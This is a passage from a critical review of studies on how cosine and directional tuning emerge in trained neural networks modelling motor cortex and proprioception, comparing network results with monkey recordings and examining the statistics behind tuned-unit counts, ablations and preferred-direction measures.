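The most obvious objection is that motorSRNN receives recordings from M1, where many neurons are already cosine-tuned. Liu and colleagues accept this and attribute the tuned units before training to the inputs. They warn that anyone who feeds biological signals into a network has to account for such inherited similarities first. They describe the tuning of the additional tuned units found after training as "not directly induced by the input".

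They divide the question of how cosine tuning arises into origination, cultivation and preservation, and claim to address only the last two. They leave to future models the question of how tuning could originate in a network with untuned inputs.

However, the additional tuning could also come from the inputs. As the previous section showed, a network can extract a cleaner cosine from tuned neurons by learning better weights. motorSRNN's task makes this explanation more likely, because its labels don't indicate how the four directions are arranged. The training error depends only on the probability the network assigns to the correct label, so mistaking up for down adds no more error than mistaking up for left.

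A simplified network shows why this matters. Suppose each label has its own input, and a layer of linear units feeds the four outputs directly through random weights. If the outputs start equal, the first step of training changes a unit's activity for each label in proportion to the difference between the unit's weight to that label's output and the average of its four weights. Four random weights have no circular order, so their pattern passes the F-test only 5% of the time. But in a network that outputs the coordinates of a movement, the same step adds a cosine to every unit's activity.

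If training raised the number of tuned units in motorSRNN well above chance, the circular order almost certainly came from the recordings. M1 activity during upward movements tends to resemble activity during leftward movements more than activity during downward ones, and a network that classifies this activity usually preserves some of that similarity.

The researchers could test this without training another network. A cosine fits a unit's four averages perfectly if the averages for left and right add up to the same total as those for up and down. The researchers could refit the units as if left were opposite up, and then as if left were opposite down. Units with random averages would count as tuned equally often under all three arrangements. If training increased the number of tuned units only under the true arrangement, the increase would reflect the geometry of movement, but if it increased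 the number equally under all three, the increase would have nothing to do with direction.

One could test how much the network adds to its inputs by scrambling them. For example, the four labels could be randomly swapped separately for each recorded neuron, so that the neuron's spike trains come from samples with a different label. The neurons would carry as much information about the label as before, but would no longer share a circular order. If training still produced additional cosine-tuned units, the case that it creates tuning absent from the recordings would be much stronger.

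Four labels also limit what the network could learn about movement. Liu and colleagues call classification a reasonable simplification and say that a more useful decoder would have to distinguish more directions or predict the hand's trajectory. Liu, Gygax and colleagues (2024) used a continuous output of this kind, finger velocity, in *Decoding finger velocity from cortical spike trains with recurrent spiking neural networks*.

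### The comparison network with five hidden units

Liu and colleagues also trained an older type of spiking network, without recurrent or feedback connections, and found no comparable cosine tuning. They conclude that a decoder must become tuned to its task, but not necessarily in a cosine pattern, so the cosine tuning in motorSRNN was not inevitable.

The comparison network had only five hidden units. Each connection had 31 weights with different time delays, from 1 to 61 milliseconds, so five units were enough to roughly match motorSRNN's number of parameters. With 157 inputs, the connections into the hidden layer alone had 157 × 5 × 31 = 24,335 weights.

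Matching the parameters is sensible for comparing accuracy, but it makes a comparison of tuned-unit counts nearly meaningless. If each unit has a 5% chance of passing through noise alone, an average of 3.2 units would pass in motorSRNN's layer of 64, and 0.25 in the comparison network's layer of five. If training doubled that chance to 10% in both networks, the average count in motorSRNN would rise from 3.2 to 6.4, and a t-test over ten runs would typically give a t of about 3.4, above the 2.1 needed for significance. In the comparison network, the count would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, with a t of about 0.95, which is not significant.

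The comparison network also had to make the correct output unit fire before the others, whereas motorSRNN sums evidence over the whole window. The comparison network's units had fixed thresholds, and it was less accurate. Any of these differences, or the small number of units, could explain its lack of tuning.

A fairer comparison would use a feedforward network with 64 hidden units and the same unit type and output rule, and would compare the share of tuned units instead of the number. The five-unit network is poor evidence for the conclusion that cosine tuning is not inevitable, though that conclusion may well be correct, since a classifier can work with many kinds of tuning.

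### The cultivation ratio

To compare different versions of motorSRNN, Liu and colleagues defined a cultivation ratio, which measures how much training increases the count relative to the average count before training:

Rₐ = (1/N) Σ (Aₖ − B̄) / B̄

Here N is the number of runs, Aₖ is the number of tuned units after training in run k, and B̄ is the average number before training.

As an invented example, suppose an average of 4 units are tuned before training, and three runs end with 6, 8 and 10 tuned units. The three terms are 2/4, 4/4 and 6/4, so the ratio is (0.5 + 1 + 1.5)/3 = 1, which means that training doubled the average count. Because every run uses the same B̄, the ratio always equals the average count after training divided by the average count before, minus 1.

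The ratio depends heavily on the starting count. A network that goes from 4 tuned units to 8 has a ratio of 1, while one that goes from 8 to 12 has a ratio of 0.5, even though both gained four units. If an ablation raises the number of tuned units in the untrained network, the ratio can fall even if the ablation has no effect on learning.

Chance fits distort the ratio further. If 3.2 units pass because of noise in each count, only 0.8 of the first network's 4 units are in excess of chance before training. That excess rises to 4.8 after training, a sixfold increase, while the second network's rises from 4.8 to 8.8, less than a doubling. Subtracting chance fits makes the two networks look even more different, but it also makes the ratio very unstable when the starting count is close to 3.2.

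The error bars on the ratio leave out the uncertainty in B̄, because an error in B̄ shifts the ratios of all ten runs together and the spread between runs does not reflect it. With a true average of 4 and roughly independent units, the average over ten runs would typically be off by about 0.6. If the average count after training is 8, the ratio is about 1.35 when B̄ is 3.4 and 0.74 when it is 4.6. Differences between ablated networks therefore need to be fairly large to be meaningful. Subtracting each run's count before training from its count after training would avoid most of these problems.

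### What the ablations support

An ablation removes or disables part of a network to see what changes. Liu and colleagues examined six features of motorSRNN in this way:

- the feedback connections
- the fixed weights of those connections
- the recurrent connections
- the second motor cortex module
- the direct route from the recordings to the output
- the initial weights that depend on the distance between units.

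They concluded that fixed feedback connections are crucial for the increase in cosine tuning. From this they predicted that feedback synapses that stay stable for long periods contribute to the same process in the motor cortex.

The feedback runs from the subcortical layer to the two cortical modules. Since that layer is closer to the output, its activity probably depends more on the label as training proceeds. Feedback could carry this information to MC1 even through random, fixed weights, and so increase the modulation of MC1's units. That would make the ablation result plausible, but it would explain stronger tuning in general better than cosine tuning in particular.

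It is also unclear how much of the effect is due to learning, because removing feedback changes MC1's activity before any training, which changes the denominator of the cultivation ratio. In addition, testing six ablations in two datasets gives 12 comparisons with the original network. If these were independent and no ablation had an effect, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one result with p < 0.05.

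The inference from the network to the brain is less certain. The feedback weights in motorSRNN are "fixed" in the sense that they start out random and training never changes them, whereas stable synapses in an adult monkey result from development and earlier learning. The monkey experiment did not manipulate feedback, so the prediction about synapses remains untested, and Liu and colleagues say only that such synapses may contribute.

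Removing the direct route from the recordings to the output, by contrast, slowed learning, slightly reduced accuracy and made the results vary significantly more between runs. Liu and colleagues compare this route to the direct connections from the cortex to motor neurons, which play a role in dexterous hand and finger movements, and suggest that these connections may also speed up motor learning.

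A direct route should help here whatever its biological counterpart does, because a weighted sum of M1 firing already decodes direction reasonably well. The researchers looked for a general benefit by training the network on spoken sounds converted into spikes, but the ablation did not noticeably slow learning there. This suggests that the benefit depends on the data, which fits both their biological interpretation and the simpler one that direction is easy to read from M1 while spoken sounds are harder to read from their spikes.

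### The resultant vector length

Liu and colleagues also asked whether the preferred directions of the tuned units were distributed symmetrically, as several studies report for M1. Their measure was the resultant vector length. Each preferred direction becomes an arrow of length 1, and the measure is the length of the average arrow:

RVL = (1/n) √((Σ cos θᵢ)² + (Σ sin θᵢ)²)

Here θᵢ is the preferred direction of unit i and n is the number of tuned units. The result is 1 if every unit prefers the same direction and 0 if the directions cancel out. For three units that prefer 0°, 90° and 180°, the first and last cancel, so the result is 1/3.

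They found a symmetrical distribution in MC1 and describe it as a population-level similarity to the motor cortex. But the measure shrinks as the number of units grows, even if nothing else changes. For directions drawn at random from an even distribution, it averages about 0.89/√n. If the ten runs together contained 40 tuned units before training and 80 afterwards, this average would fall from 0.14 to 0.10.

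The Rayleigh test, a standard test for a single preferred direction in a sample, corrects for this. For reasonably large samples, its p-value is approximately:

p ≈ e^(−n × RVL²)

An RVL of 0.2 gives a p-value of 0.20 with 40 units and 0.04 with 80, so it is evidence of asymmetry only in the larger sample.

A low RVL is also compatible with very uneven distributions. If half of the units prefer 0° and half prefer 180°, the arrows cancel and the RVL is exactly 0. This distribution meets Liu and colleagues' definition of symmetry, which requires equally many units at each angle and at the opposite one, but its preferred directions do not cover the circle.

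This matters because the F-test with four directions can favour units that prefer one of the four diagonals. Four equal clusters at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315° have an RVL of 0, so an artefact of the test could look like a biological property. Multiplying every angle by four before computing the RVL would reveal the clusters, because all four diagonals become 180° and the RVL becomes 1. Doubling the angles would likewise reveal two opposite clusters. Neither calculation requires new data.

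### The experiment in monkeys

Liu and colleagues designed their second animal experiment to test whether training would increase cosine tuning in M1 as it had in MC1. Monkey C05 took part again, along with a third monkey, B11. Both learned to move a cursor to one of four targets by changing their M1 activity, without a joystick. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, converted the activity into cursor velocity every 30 milliseconds.

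Each monkey completed four sessions, about a month apart. The researchers chose the long intervals so that the electrodes would pick up largely different groups of neurons, which would make the result less dependent on one sample. A session had three stages:

1. In the "look" block, the researchers recorded activity to build a new decoder. This block provided the count before training.
2. In several assisted blocks, the computer helped push the cursor towards the target, and the researchers gradually reduced the help.
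3. In the pure brain-control blocks, the monkey had to move the cursor without help. These blocks provided the count after training.

The number of blocks depended on how long the monkey was willing to continue. The number of cosine-tuned neurons rose from the look block to pure brain control, and the researchers reported that the increase persisted during training. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that learning a new task increases the number of cosine-tuned neurons in M1.

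The experiment goes further than most comparisons between networks and brains because the researchers made a prediction from the network and then collected new data. It also avoids the problem of inherited tuning, since the recorded neurons are the ones that might change. Still, the analogy with motorSRNN is loose. The network's M1 neurons are fixed inputs, and the changes happen in a layer that receives their activity, whereas the monkeys' M1 neurons must change their own activity and receive continuous feedback from the cursor.

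The biggest weakness is the look block, in which the monkey did not yet control the cursor. The two counts therefore differ in the monkey's situation as well as its stage of learning. An animal that is trying to move a cursor may be more attentive and may modulate its neurons more strongly before it has learned anything. With four averages per neuron, stronger modulation is enough to raise the count.

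The assisted blocks could help separate the two explanations. If the count jumped in the first assisted block and then stayed level, the change of situation would be the simpler explanation. If it grew as the monkey improved, learning would be more likely. But the assistance complicates the comparison because it also changes how much the monkey needs to do.

The decoder is another problem. In its usual form for this task, a Kalman filter assumes that each neuron's firing depends linearly on cursor velocity:

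firing rate = baseline + h₁ × horizontal velocity + h₂ × vertical velocity

At a constant speed, this is the cosine model. The decoder therefore works best when neurons are cosine-tuned, and a monkey that succeeds with it must produce activity that differs between targets in roughly the way the decoder's model predicts. The task itself may partly require the increase in tuned neurons under pure brain control. Repeating the experiment with a decoder based on another kind of tuning would show whether learning favours cosine tuning even when the task doesn't require it.

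The researchers also refitted the decoder in every assisted and pure block, using activity from the block before, so the monkey and the decoder were adapting to each other. Refitting does not directly change how a neuron fires, but it changes how each neuron moves the cursor, and so which patterns of activity bring a reward. Nobody can tell from the final count how much the monkey would have changed with a fixed decoder. Liu and colleagues used new decoders for each session so that the monkeys would learn several tasks and the result would be more general.

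The numbers are also small. The decoder used one neuron from each working electrode, so each session had at most 96, of which up to 4.8 would be expected to pass the F-test by chance. The researchers compared the counts before and after training with a two-sample t-test, using four sessions from each monkey. A paired test would have been more appropriate because both counts come from the same session, and it would usually be more sensitive.

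A simple improvement would be to add a second look block at the end of each session, which would put the monkey in the same situation as at the start, but after training. If the number of tuned neurons remained high, that would be good evidence of a lasting change in M1. If it returned to its earlier level, the increase would have come from controlling the cursor.

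## When training leaves tuning unchanged or removes it

Training increased the number of tuned units in motorSRNN, but it does not always do so. In *Contrasting action and posture coding with hierarchical deep neural network models*, Sandbrink, Mamidanna and colleagues trained identical networks on two tasks and compared each with its untrained copy. Directional tuning remained about as common after training on one task but almost vanished after training on the other.

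These networks model proprioception, the sense of where the limbs are and how they are moving, so their biological counterpart is the primary somatosensory cortex instead of M1. Many neurons there are also broadly tuned to the direction of arm movements.

### The same network on two tasks

The inputs imitate muscle spindles, receptors that respond to a muscle's length and to how fast it is stretching. Sandbrink and colleagues started from 2,858 recordings of one person writing the 20 letters that need only one pen stroke. They enlarged the letters to fit a 10-centimetre square, varied their size, slant and speed, and rotated them by up to 30° either way. They placed the letters on 26 horizontal and 18 vertical planes within reach of a simulated human arm. A biomechanical model computed the lengths of 25 arm muscles, and how fast each length changed, as the hand traced each letter. The movements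 are passive, as if someone else were guiding the arm.

The network had to name the letter in the recognition task and give the hand's coordinates at every moment in the position task. The position task is much easier. Linear regression on the inputs locates the hand with an average error of 1.72 centimetres, while simple classifiers recognise the letters poorly.

The researchers tried 50 designs for each of three types of network and kept the best letter recogniser of each type. For each of these three designs, they drew five sets of random initial weights and trained each set once on the recognition task and once, separately, on the position task. This gave five matched trios per design, each with an untrained network, a recognition network and a position network that shared initial weights.

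The most detailed results are for a network whose first four layers combine signals across muscles and whose last four combine them over time. When trained to recognise letters, it named 98.9% correctly, compared with 5% before training. When trained instead to locate the hand, it had an average error of 0.22 centimetres.

The threshold for directional tuning, a held-out R² of 0.2, was much stricter than the one Prud'homme and Kalaska (1994) used in the monkey recordings that served as the comparison. The share of tuned units in a network therefore cannot be compared with the share of tuned neurons in that experiment, but networks can still be compared with each other.

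### Directional tuning layer by layer

In the recognition networks, directional tuning was prominent in layers 1 to 6 and had faded by layer 8. The position networks had almost none, and their units were tuned to hand position instead. The median R² for direction, which does not depend on the threshold of 0.2, differed significantly between the two kinds of network in all eight layers. The difference was clearest in layer 3 (t = 41.46 with 4 degrees of freedom) and weakest in layer 7 (t = 3.47, p = 0.026).

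The untrained networks had a similar amount of directional tuning to the networks trained to recognise letters. The inputs already vary with direction, and random weights pass this variation on. Recognition training therefore preserved existing tuning, while position training removed it. Without the untrained networks for comparison, one would probably conclude that learning to recognise letters produces the tuning.

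If anything, tuning extended deeper in the untrained networks, which had some direction-tuned units in layer 7, while the trained recognition networks had none in layers 7 or 8.

The similar tuning in the first few layers may only mean that training changed little there, since their overall activity stayed close to that of the untrained copies. Overall activity did diverge in the middle and final layers, so the tuning that stayed similar in the middle layers is more informative.

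The finding that tuning was "similar" is also fairly loose. The researchers compared the distribution of R² in each layer and its 90th percentile, averaged over the five networks. Five pairs of networks are too few to rule out a modest difference, because a paired t-test would detect one only if the average difference exceeded about 1.24 times the standard deviation of the differences.

Silent units further complicate the comparison, because training could have raised the number of tuned units just by activating silent ones. In one example network, Sandbrink and colleagues excluded 351 of the 3,890 tuning scores before training and 12 after recognition training. Each unit had five scores, so if nearly all the exclusions were due to constant activity, about 70 units were silent before training and two or three afterwards.

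### Adding velocity to the target

In eLife's public reviews of *Contrasting action and posture coding with hierarchical deep neural network models*, one reviewer doubted that the position task was a fair alternative. The reviewer argued that a system that controls an arm may need to estimate velocity, acceleration and the state of the muscles as well as position, and expected that a network also trained to estimate velocity would probably develop direction-tuned units.

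Sandbrink and colleagues ran the experiment, and the prediction failed. Networks trained on both position and velocity also lost their directional tuning, in all three types of network. Their intermediate layers had only slightly more velocity-tuned units than those of networks trained on position alone. They also represented velocity less well than the recognition networks did, even though they were trained to output it.

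This result is hard to explain. In the original position task, direction is irrelevant, and any direction signal that reaches the output adds to the error, so training can reduce the error by suppressing it. This explanation doesn't apply when the network must also output velocity. Perhaps the units mixed velocity with position, so that direction alone accounted for little of their variance. But a decoder that used all the units in a layer also recovered direction less accurately than it did from the recognition networks, so mixing within single units is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

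Recognition training may preserve directional tuning because letters differ in the directions of their strokes, and a rotation of at most 30° leaves most of those differences intact. Direction might be less useful to a network trained on letters at every orientation.

The other reviewer, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, pointed out that the two original tasks differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference produces the result. The velocity experiment only partly answers this objection, because letter recognition still differs from both other tasks. It requires one label per movement instead of a continuous output, and the location of the hand is irrelevant.

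In response to the reviews, Sandbrink and colleagues also toned down their conclusion. They wrote that they aimed to show that training on a higher-level task is enough to produce the kinds of tuning found in the brain, and that they did not want to claim that proprioception recognises actions at the expense of tracking the limb. Since untrained networks also had directional tuning, the argument that training is enough has to rest on properties that training changed.

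### How training changed the preferred directions

Most of the inputs that track muscle velocity have preferred directions along a single axis, which points forwards and slightly away from the body. Prud'homme and Kalaska found a much more even spread in the somatosensory cortex. To measure evenness, Sandbrink and colleagues sorted the preferred directions of each layer's tuned units into 18 bins of 20° and added up the deviations from an even distribution. In symbols:

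D = (1/N) Σ |nₖ − N/18|

N is the number of tuned units and nₖ is the number in bin k. D is 0 if every bin holds the same number of units and 1.89 if one bin holds all the units.

In layers 3 to 6, preferred directions were more evenly spread in the recognition networks than in their untrained copies (p = 0.024, 0.005, 0.010 and 0.004, respectively). Only layers 4 and 6 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the six layers that had tuned units in both. The other two types of network showed the same difference, but more weakly. In networks trained on position and velocity, preferred directions were spread at least as unevenly as in the untrained ones.

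Like the resultant vector length, D has the weakness that it falls as the number of tuned units rises. For directions drawn at random from an even distribution, D averages 0.47 with 50 units and 0.33 with 100. This bias probably does not explain the result, since tuning was about equally common before and after training. If the recognition networks had fewer tuned units in layer 6, as they did in layer 7, the bias would work against the reported difference.

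The evidence on stability is stronger. The researchers refitted each unit's tuning curve on every plane and measured how far its preferred direction moved from its value on a central plane. In layers 3 to 6, preferred directions moved less across the vertical planes in the recognition networks than in the untrained ones (p ≤ 0.0018). Across the horizontal planes, the difference was significant in layers 4 to 6. The inputs' preferred directions shifted only about half as much across the horizontal planes as across the vertical ones, which left less shift for training to reduce.

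Greater stability makes sense for this task because a letter stays the same wherever the hand writes it. Ajemian and colleagues asked whether preferred directions stay fixed in space or change with the arm's posture. On that question, recognition training made the units behave more as if they followed the hand's direction in space.

| Network | Tuning to direction | Tuning to position | Preferred directions |
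|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Common | Some | Concentrated along the inputs' main axis |
| Trained on letters | About as common | Less than untrained | More even and more stable in middle layers |
| Trained on position | Almost none | More than untrained | Too few tuned units to assess |
| Trained on position and velocity | Mostly lost | More than untrained | At least as uneven as untrained |

### What the controls contribute

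Comparing each trained network with an untrained copy that has the same initial weights makes small changes easier to detect. In an invented example, five networks have 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of their units tuned before training, and 24%, 36%, 45%, 53% and 67% after. A paired test gives t = 7.1, well above the 2.8 needed for significance. A two-sample test, which ignores the pairing, gives t = 0.49. Liu and colleagues used the two-sample test for motorSRNN.

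Vision research offers a similar case. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network designed for visual object recognition*, showed pictures of dots to a network that had learned to classify photographs. Some units responded most to a particular number of dots and less to numbers further away, much like number-selective neurons in monkeys. This suggested that learning to recognise objects could give a network a rudimentary sense of number. But Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, found number-selective units in a network with random weights. They traced the tuning to units summing inputs that each steadily rise or fall with the number of dots. The presence of such units is therefore not evidence of learning, although training may still change them.

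Sandbrink and colleagues needed a second task because comparison with an untrained network cannot show whether a change comes from the particular task or from training of any kind. Preferred directions became more evenly spread after training on letters but not after training on position and velocity, so this change is not a general consequence of training.

Using several sets of initial weights matters because units in the same network are not independent. The 104 units in the first layer of the eight-layer network share only eight filters (sets of weights), each applied at 13 positions among the muscles. Testing these units as separate observations would greatly overstate the evidence. Sandbrink and colleagues instead treated each network as one observation, which leaves only 4 degrees of freedom but is much safer. Even so, all five networks learned from the same handwriting and the same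 simulated arm, so their agreement is weak evidence about other movements or bodies.

Finally, a count alone would have missed the main effect of recognition training, which was on the preferred directions.

### Predicting the activity of real neurons

The editors and reviewers regretted that Sandbrink and colleagues had not tested their networks quantitatively against brain recordings. The researchers replied that they knew of no suitable human recordings and had begun work with a model of a macaque's arm.

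In *Task-driven neural network models predict neural dynamics of proprioception*, Marin Vargas, Bisi and colleagues (2024) trained 350 network designs on each of 16 tasks, 5,600 networks in all, using simulated signals from 39 macaque arm muscles. They compared the networks with recordings from five monkeys performing a centre-out task. The recordings covered 159 neurons in the cuneate nucleus, a relay in the brainstem, and 87 in area 2 of the somatosensory cortex.

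For each network, the researchers kept the weights fixed and supplied the spindle signals that the monkey's movements would have produced. They reduced each layer's activity to 75 components and used regression to predict every neuron's firing from those components. They scored the predictions by the share of variance they explained on held-out trials.

On some trials the monkey reached for a target, and on others the handle unexpectedly pushed its arm for 130 milliseconds. During active reaches, networks trained to estimate both the position and the velocity of the limb predicted the neurons' activity best, and clearly better than untrained networks. During the passive pushes, trained networks were often no better than untrained ones, and some were worse. The passive data were scarcer and covered shorter movements, so Marin Vargas and colleagues cut the active data down to match. Trained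 networks still outperformed untrained ones on the active reaches.

They suggest that during voluntary movement, motor areas send the cuneate nucleus and the somatosensory cortex a prediction of the limb's state, which would be absent when a push is unexpected. *Area 2 of primary somatosensory cortex encodes kinematics of the whole arm* provides independent evidence that area 2 represents active and passive movements differently. But the networks are only indirect evidence for such a signal. Their training data contained only passive movements, so one might have expected training to help most with the passive pushes. In their commentary *Artificial intelligence meets body sense*, van Dyck, Bremmer and Dobs (2024) note that it is still unclear how a model could adequately represent passive movement.

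This ranking of tasks fits poorly with the earlier study by Sandbrink and colleagues. In that study, networks trained to recognise actions had the directional tuning that made them resemble the somatosensory cortex, while networks trained on position and velocity had lost most of it. In the later study, the networks trained on position and velocity predicted the neurons best, and those trained to recognise actions predicted neural activity during active reaches worse than untrained networks did. The two studies used different arms and networks, so the comparison is not exact.

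The two measures can also disagree because regression can combine units in any proportion, so it can reconstruct a direction-tuned neuron from units that are not individually tuned to direction. A layer can therefore predict neurons well with few tuned units, or poorly with many.

These rankings may also be unstable. *Action recognition best explains neural activity in cuneate nucleus* (2022), an earlier conference abstract by the same group, compared only three tasks and reached the opposite conclusion. Adding more tasks cannot by itself explain the reversal, because estimating hand position also beat action recognition in the later study. Some other change in the networks, the data or the analysis must be responsible.

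### Illusions in trained networks

Another way to compare a network with the nervous system is to see whether both make the same mistakes. Vibrating a tendon at around 100 pulses per second makes people feel that the attached muscle is longer than it is. Vibrating the biceps tendon therefore makes the elbow seem straighter, and vibrating the triceps tendon makes it seem more bent.

Perez Rotondo, Simos and colleagues (2025), in *Deep‐learning models of the ascending proprioceptive pathway are subject to illusions*, trained networks to estimate wrist position and joint angles from simulated spindle signals. The training data included no vibration, but the researchers then added it to the inputs while the simulated arm held still in 100 postures. The estimated elbow angle shifted in the same directions as in people, and the error grew with vibration frequency up to a point and then shrank.

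Part of this follows from the inputs. The simulated spindles' firing keeps pace with the vibration up to a maximum frequency and then declines, so it is unsurprising that the illusion does too. Extra firing from a muscle would also mislead a simple linear decoder if firing normally increases with the muscle's length. The illusion is therefore better evidence that the network relies on these signals than that it processes them as the brain does.

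The effect also varied between networks. Perez Rotondo and colleagues trained 20 of them, using four sets of initial weights for each of five simulated spindle settings. All were similarly accurate on ordinary movements, with an average wrist error of 0.57 centimetres on the handwriting data. Yet the illusion nearly disappeared with some spindle settings, and the triceps illusion changed direction with others. Each network responded consistently across postures, so testing a single network in 100 postures would have made the result look far more reliable than it was. Tuned units could also vary between networks, because networks that perform a task equally well may still differ in their internal responses.

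None of these experiments trains a full control loop, which was the eLife reviewer's main request. The networks receive signals from an arm that they never move. Sandbrink and colleagues defend this as a way to study one sense in isolation, as vision researchers do, and agree that adding a motor system is a key next step. The loss of directional tuning in the position networks shows only that estimating where the hand is does not require such tuning. Direction may matter much more for moving the hand to a target.

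## Networks that control a simulated arm

A network that drives an arm has to produce the muscle commands, and the resulting movements determine the feedback it receives. Researchers can also retrain the same network design with a different body, which is impossible with a monkey. They have used this mainly to find out why some preferred directions are more common than others, and have paid less attention to how many units are tuned.

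### An early model of reaching

Burnod, Grandguillaume and colleagues (1992), in *Visuomotor Transformations Underlying Arm Movements toward Visual Targets*, wanted to explain why the preferred directions of neurons in M1 and the premotor cortex rotate when a monkey starts its reach from a different place. In their model, each unit combines two vectors. V points from the hand's starting position to the target, and P describes the position of the arm:

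activity = P · (M V)

M is a matrix of weights specific to the unit. As long as the arm starts from the same place, P and M combine into a fixed vector D, and the unit's activity is D · V. This equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so the unit is exactly cosine-tuned and its preferred direction is that of D. If the arm starts elsewhere, P changes, and so does the preferred direction.

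The network learned its weights from spontaneous movements. As with other linear units with directional inputs, the weights determine each unit's preferred direction but not the shape of its tuning curve.

Burnod and colleagues also assumed that preferred directions are spread evenly through space, as the recordings of the time suggested. This made the population vector point along the movement, but the model could not explain an uneven spread. Researchers who later recorded from M1 during reaches in a horizontal plane found that preferred directions clustered around two roughly opposite directions.

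### Why preferred directions cluster

In *Preference distributions of primary motor cortex neurons reflect control solutions optimized for limb biomechanics*, Lillicrap and Scott (2013) trained networks to move a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The units' preferred directions clustered around 135° and 325°, much like those in M1. The clusters disappeared when the network controlled a point mass, a single movable point with no joints. In *Temporal evolution of both premotor and motor cortical tuning properties reflect changes*, Suminski, Mardoum and colleagues (2015) add that when Lillicrap and Scott altered the limb's physics in several other ways, the clusters moved predictably towards the movements that needed the most muscle activity.

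A simplified network shows how a limb could have this effect. Suppose that many linear units drive a few muscles through fixed random weights, as in Lillicrap and Scott's networks, and that training finds the smallest total squared activity that produces the right commands. The activity of unit i is then approximately proportional to:

Σ wᵢⱼ uⱼ(θ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to muscle j, and uⱼ(θ) is the command that muscle j needs for a movement in direction θ. Each unit's tuning curve is a random mixture of the muscles' tuning curves. If the muscle commands vary more strongly along one axis than across it, more units will prefer directions near that axis, as they do when a network's inputs are skewed. The weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so equally many units prefer each end of the axis, forming two opposite clusters. A point mass pulled equally strongly along all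 four diagonals has no such axis, so its units' preferred directions are evenly spread.

This explanation relies on keeping total squared activity low, as Todorov's proof does, and it leaves out feedback and changes over time. Tsytsarev and colleagues likewise link the preferred directions in M1 to differences in the limb's mechanics between directions (mechanical anisotropies), but they add that the true distribution may be more complex.

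### The MotorNet replication

Codol and colleagues repeated the comparison with MotorNet, their open-source software for training networks to control simulated bodies. Each network had one recurrent layer of 90 gated units, which learn how much of their previous activity to keep. The original study used up to 1,000 simpler units. Eight networks controlled an arm with two joints and six muscles, and another eight controlled a point mass with four muscles.

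Training consisted of about 2.5 million simulated trials with random starting positions and random targets, and none of the networks practised the centre-out task. Half of the trials had no go signal, so that the network would learn to wait. The training objective penalised distance from the target, muscle activity, the units' own activity and large weights.

The researchers then tested each network on 24 targets, 15° apart and 10 centimetres from the start. Their regression has a separate coefficient for each target, so each coefficient equals the unit's average activity for that target. A unit's preferred direction is the target with the largest average, ignoring its sign. Because the regression fits the 24 averages perfectly, it leaves no error for an F-test. Every unit therefore receives a preferred direction, and the study gives no count of tuned units.

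Preferred directions were skewed in all eight networks that controlled an arm and in none of the eight that controlled a point mass. Codol and colleagues report no significance test, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance. If the type of body made no difference, the probability that the eight skewed networks would be exactly the eight with an arm is 1 in 12,870.

Ignoring the sign of the averages is unlikely to have created the skew. Doing so can reverse the preferred direction of a unit that the movement mostly suppresses, which could split one cluster into two opposite ones. But if the preferred directions were evenly distributed, reversing some of them at random would not make them uneven.

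The replication also strengthens the original finding in one respect. Lillicrap and Scott fixed the weights from the units to the muscles, so the units had to adapt to them. In MotorNet these weights start so close to zero that the arm could hardly move unless training changed them. The units' preferred directions still became skewed, although the network could in principle have kept them evenly spread and let the output weights convert direction into muscle commands.

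### Changing the body

Counting tuned units would probably have missed this difference. Both kinds of network receive the target's coordinates, so many of their units would be tuned to direction with either body, and even before training. The distribution of preferred directions is more informative because the researchers chose the body and can predict from the limb's mechanics where the clusters should be. A rise in the count during training, by contrast, can come from stronger modulation, less noise or cleaner use of tuned inputs, as in motorSRNN.

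Even so, swapping an arm for a point mass changes several things at once:

| | Arm | Point mass |
|---|---|---|
| Joints | Two | None |
| Muscles | Six, with force that depends on length and speed | Four, with force proportional to activation |
| Muscle feedback to the network | 12 signals | 8 signals |
| Training positions | Spread evenly over joint angles | Spread evenly over the plane |

Muscle feedback is a particular concern because it can skew preferred directions even in a network with random weights. In MotorNet it reaches the network after only 20 milliseconds, so once the arm starts to move, it could influence much of the 150-millisecond window over which the researchers averaged each unit's activity. To test whether feedback alone explains the skew, researchers could record all the inputs during a trained network's reaches and replay them to a copy that has the network's weights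 from before training. If the copy's preferred directions were evenly spread, the skew would have to come from training.

The training positions matter less, because Suminski and colleagues found the same kind of clustering in networks they trained on 16 evenly spaced directions. The arm networks' training may have included some directions more often than others, since positions spread evenly over joint angles need not produce hand movements spread evenly over directions.

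They also compared two more similar bodies, both arms with the same joints and six muscles. In one arm, the force of each muscle depended on its length and speed, as in a real muscle, and in the other it did not. For each arm, the researchers trained eight networks, each with 100 units in an input layer and 500 in an output layer. Preferred directions in the output layer formed two opposite clusters with either arm, so the skew does not require realistic muscles. But with realistic muscles, the axis of the clusters rotated clockwise from around the start of the movement (p < 10⁻⁸), while with simplified muscles it did not rotate significantly (p = 0.5).

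Monkeys showed a similar rotation. Suminski and colleagues recorded from six macaques reaching for eight targets and fitted each neuron's firing with a cosine. In M1, the axis of the clusters was at 160° while the monkeys waited and at 115° during the movement. The two premotor areas they recorded from also had two clusters during movement, so this pattern is not unique to M1.

The timing does not match exactly. In M1 the rotation began about 400 milliseconds before the arm moved, when the reach could not yet have changed the muscles' length or speed. The realistic muscles may therefore explain the later part of the rotation better than its beginning. A network could also prepare for the change in advance, but the simulated rotation started only around movement onset.

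Of the same 858 recordings of M1 neurons, 835 (97.3%) passed the F-test in at least one of three periods of the task. Testing three periods raises the false-positive rate for an untuned neuron from 5% to about 14%, but that explains very little of such a high share. Because nearly every neuron passed, the count of tuned neurons can hardly differ between conditions and so reveals little, even though the preferred directions clearly changed between waiting and moving.

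### Loads and reaches

If a unit's preferred direction depends on the muscles it helps to drive, the same muscles should also influence its activity when the arm is still. In *Modelling motor cortex using neural network control laws* (Lillicrap, 2014), units in networks that learned both to reach and to hold a posture developed preferences for certain movement directions and for certain forces during posture. Both patterns resembled those in M1. The model therefore suggests that neurons that respond most to similar loads on a stationary arm should also prefer similar reaching directions.

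*Primary motor cortex neurons classified in a postural task predict muscle activation* (2016) describes a test of this idea in rhesus monkeys. The researchers associated each neuron with a group of muscles based on its activity in a postural task, then examined its activity during reaching. They first tried the method on a network that controlled a two-joint arm, because in the network they could compare each unit's activity with its actual connections.

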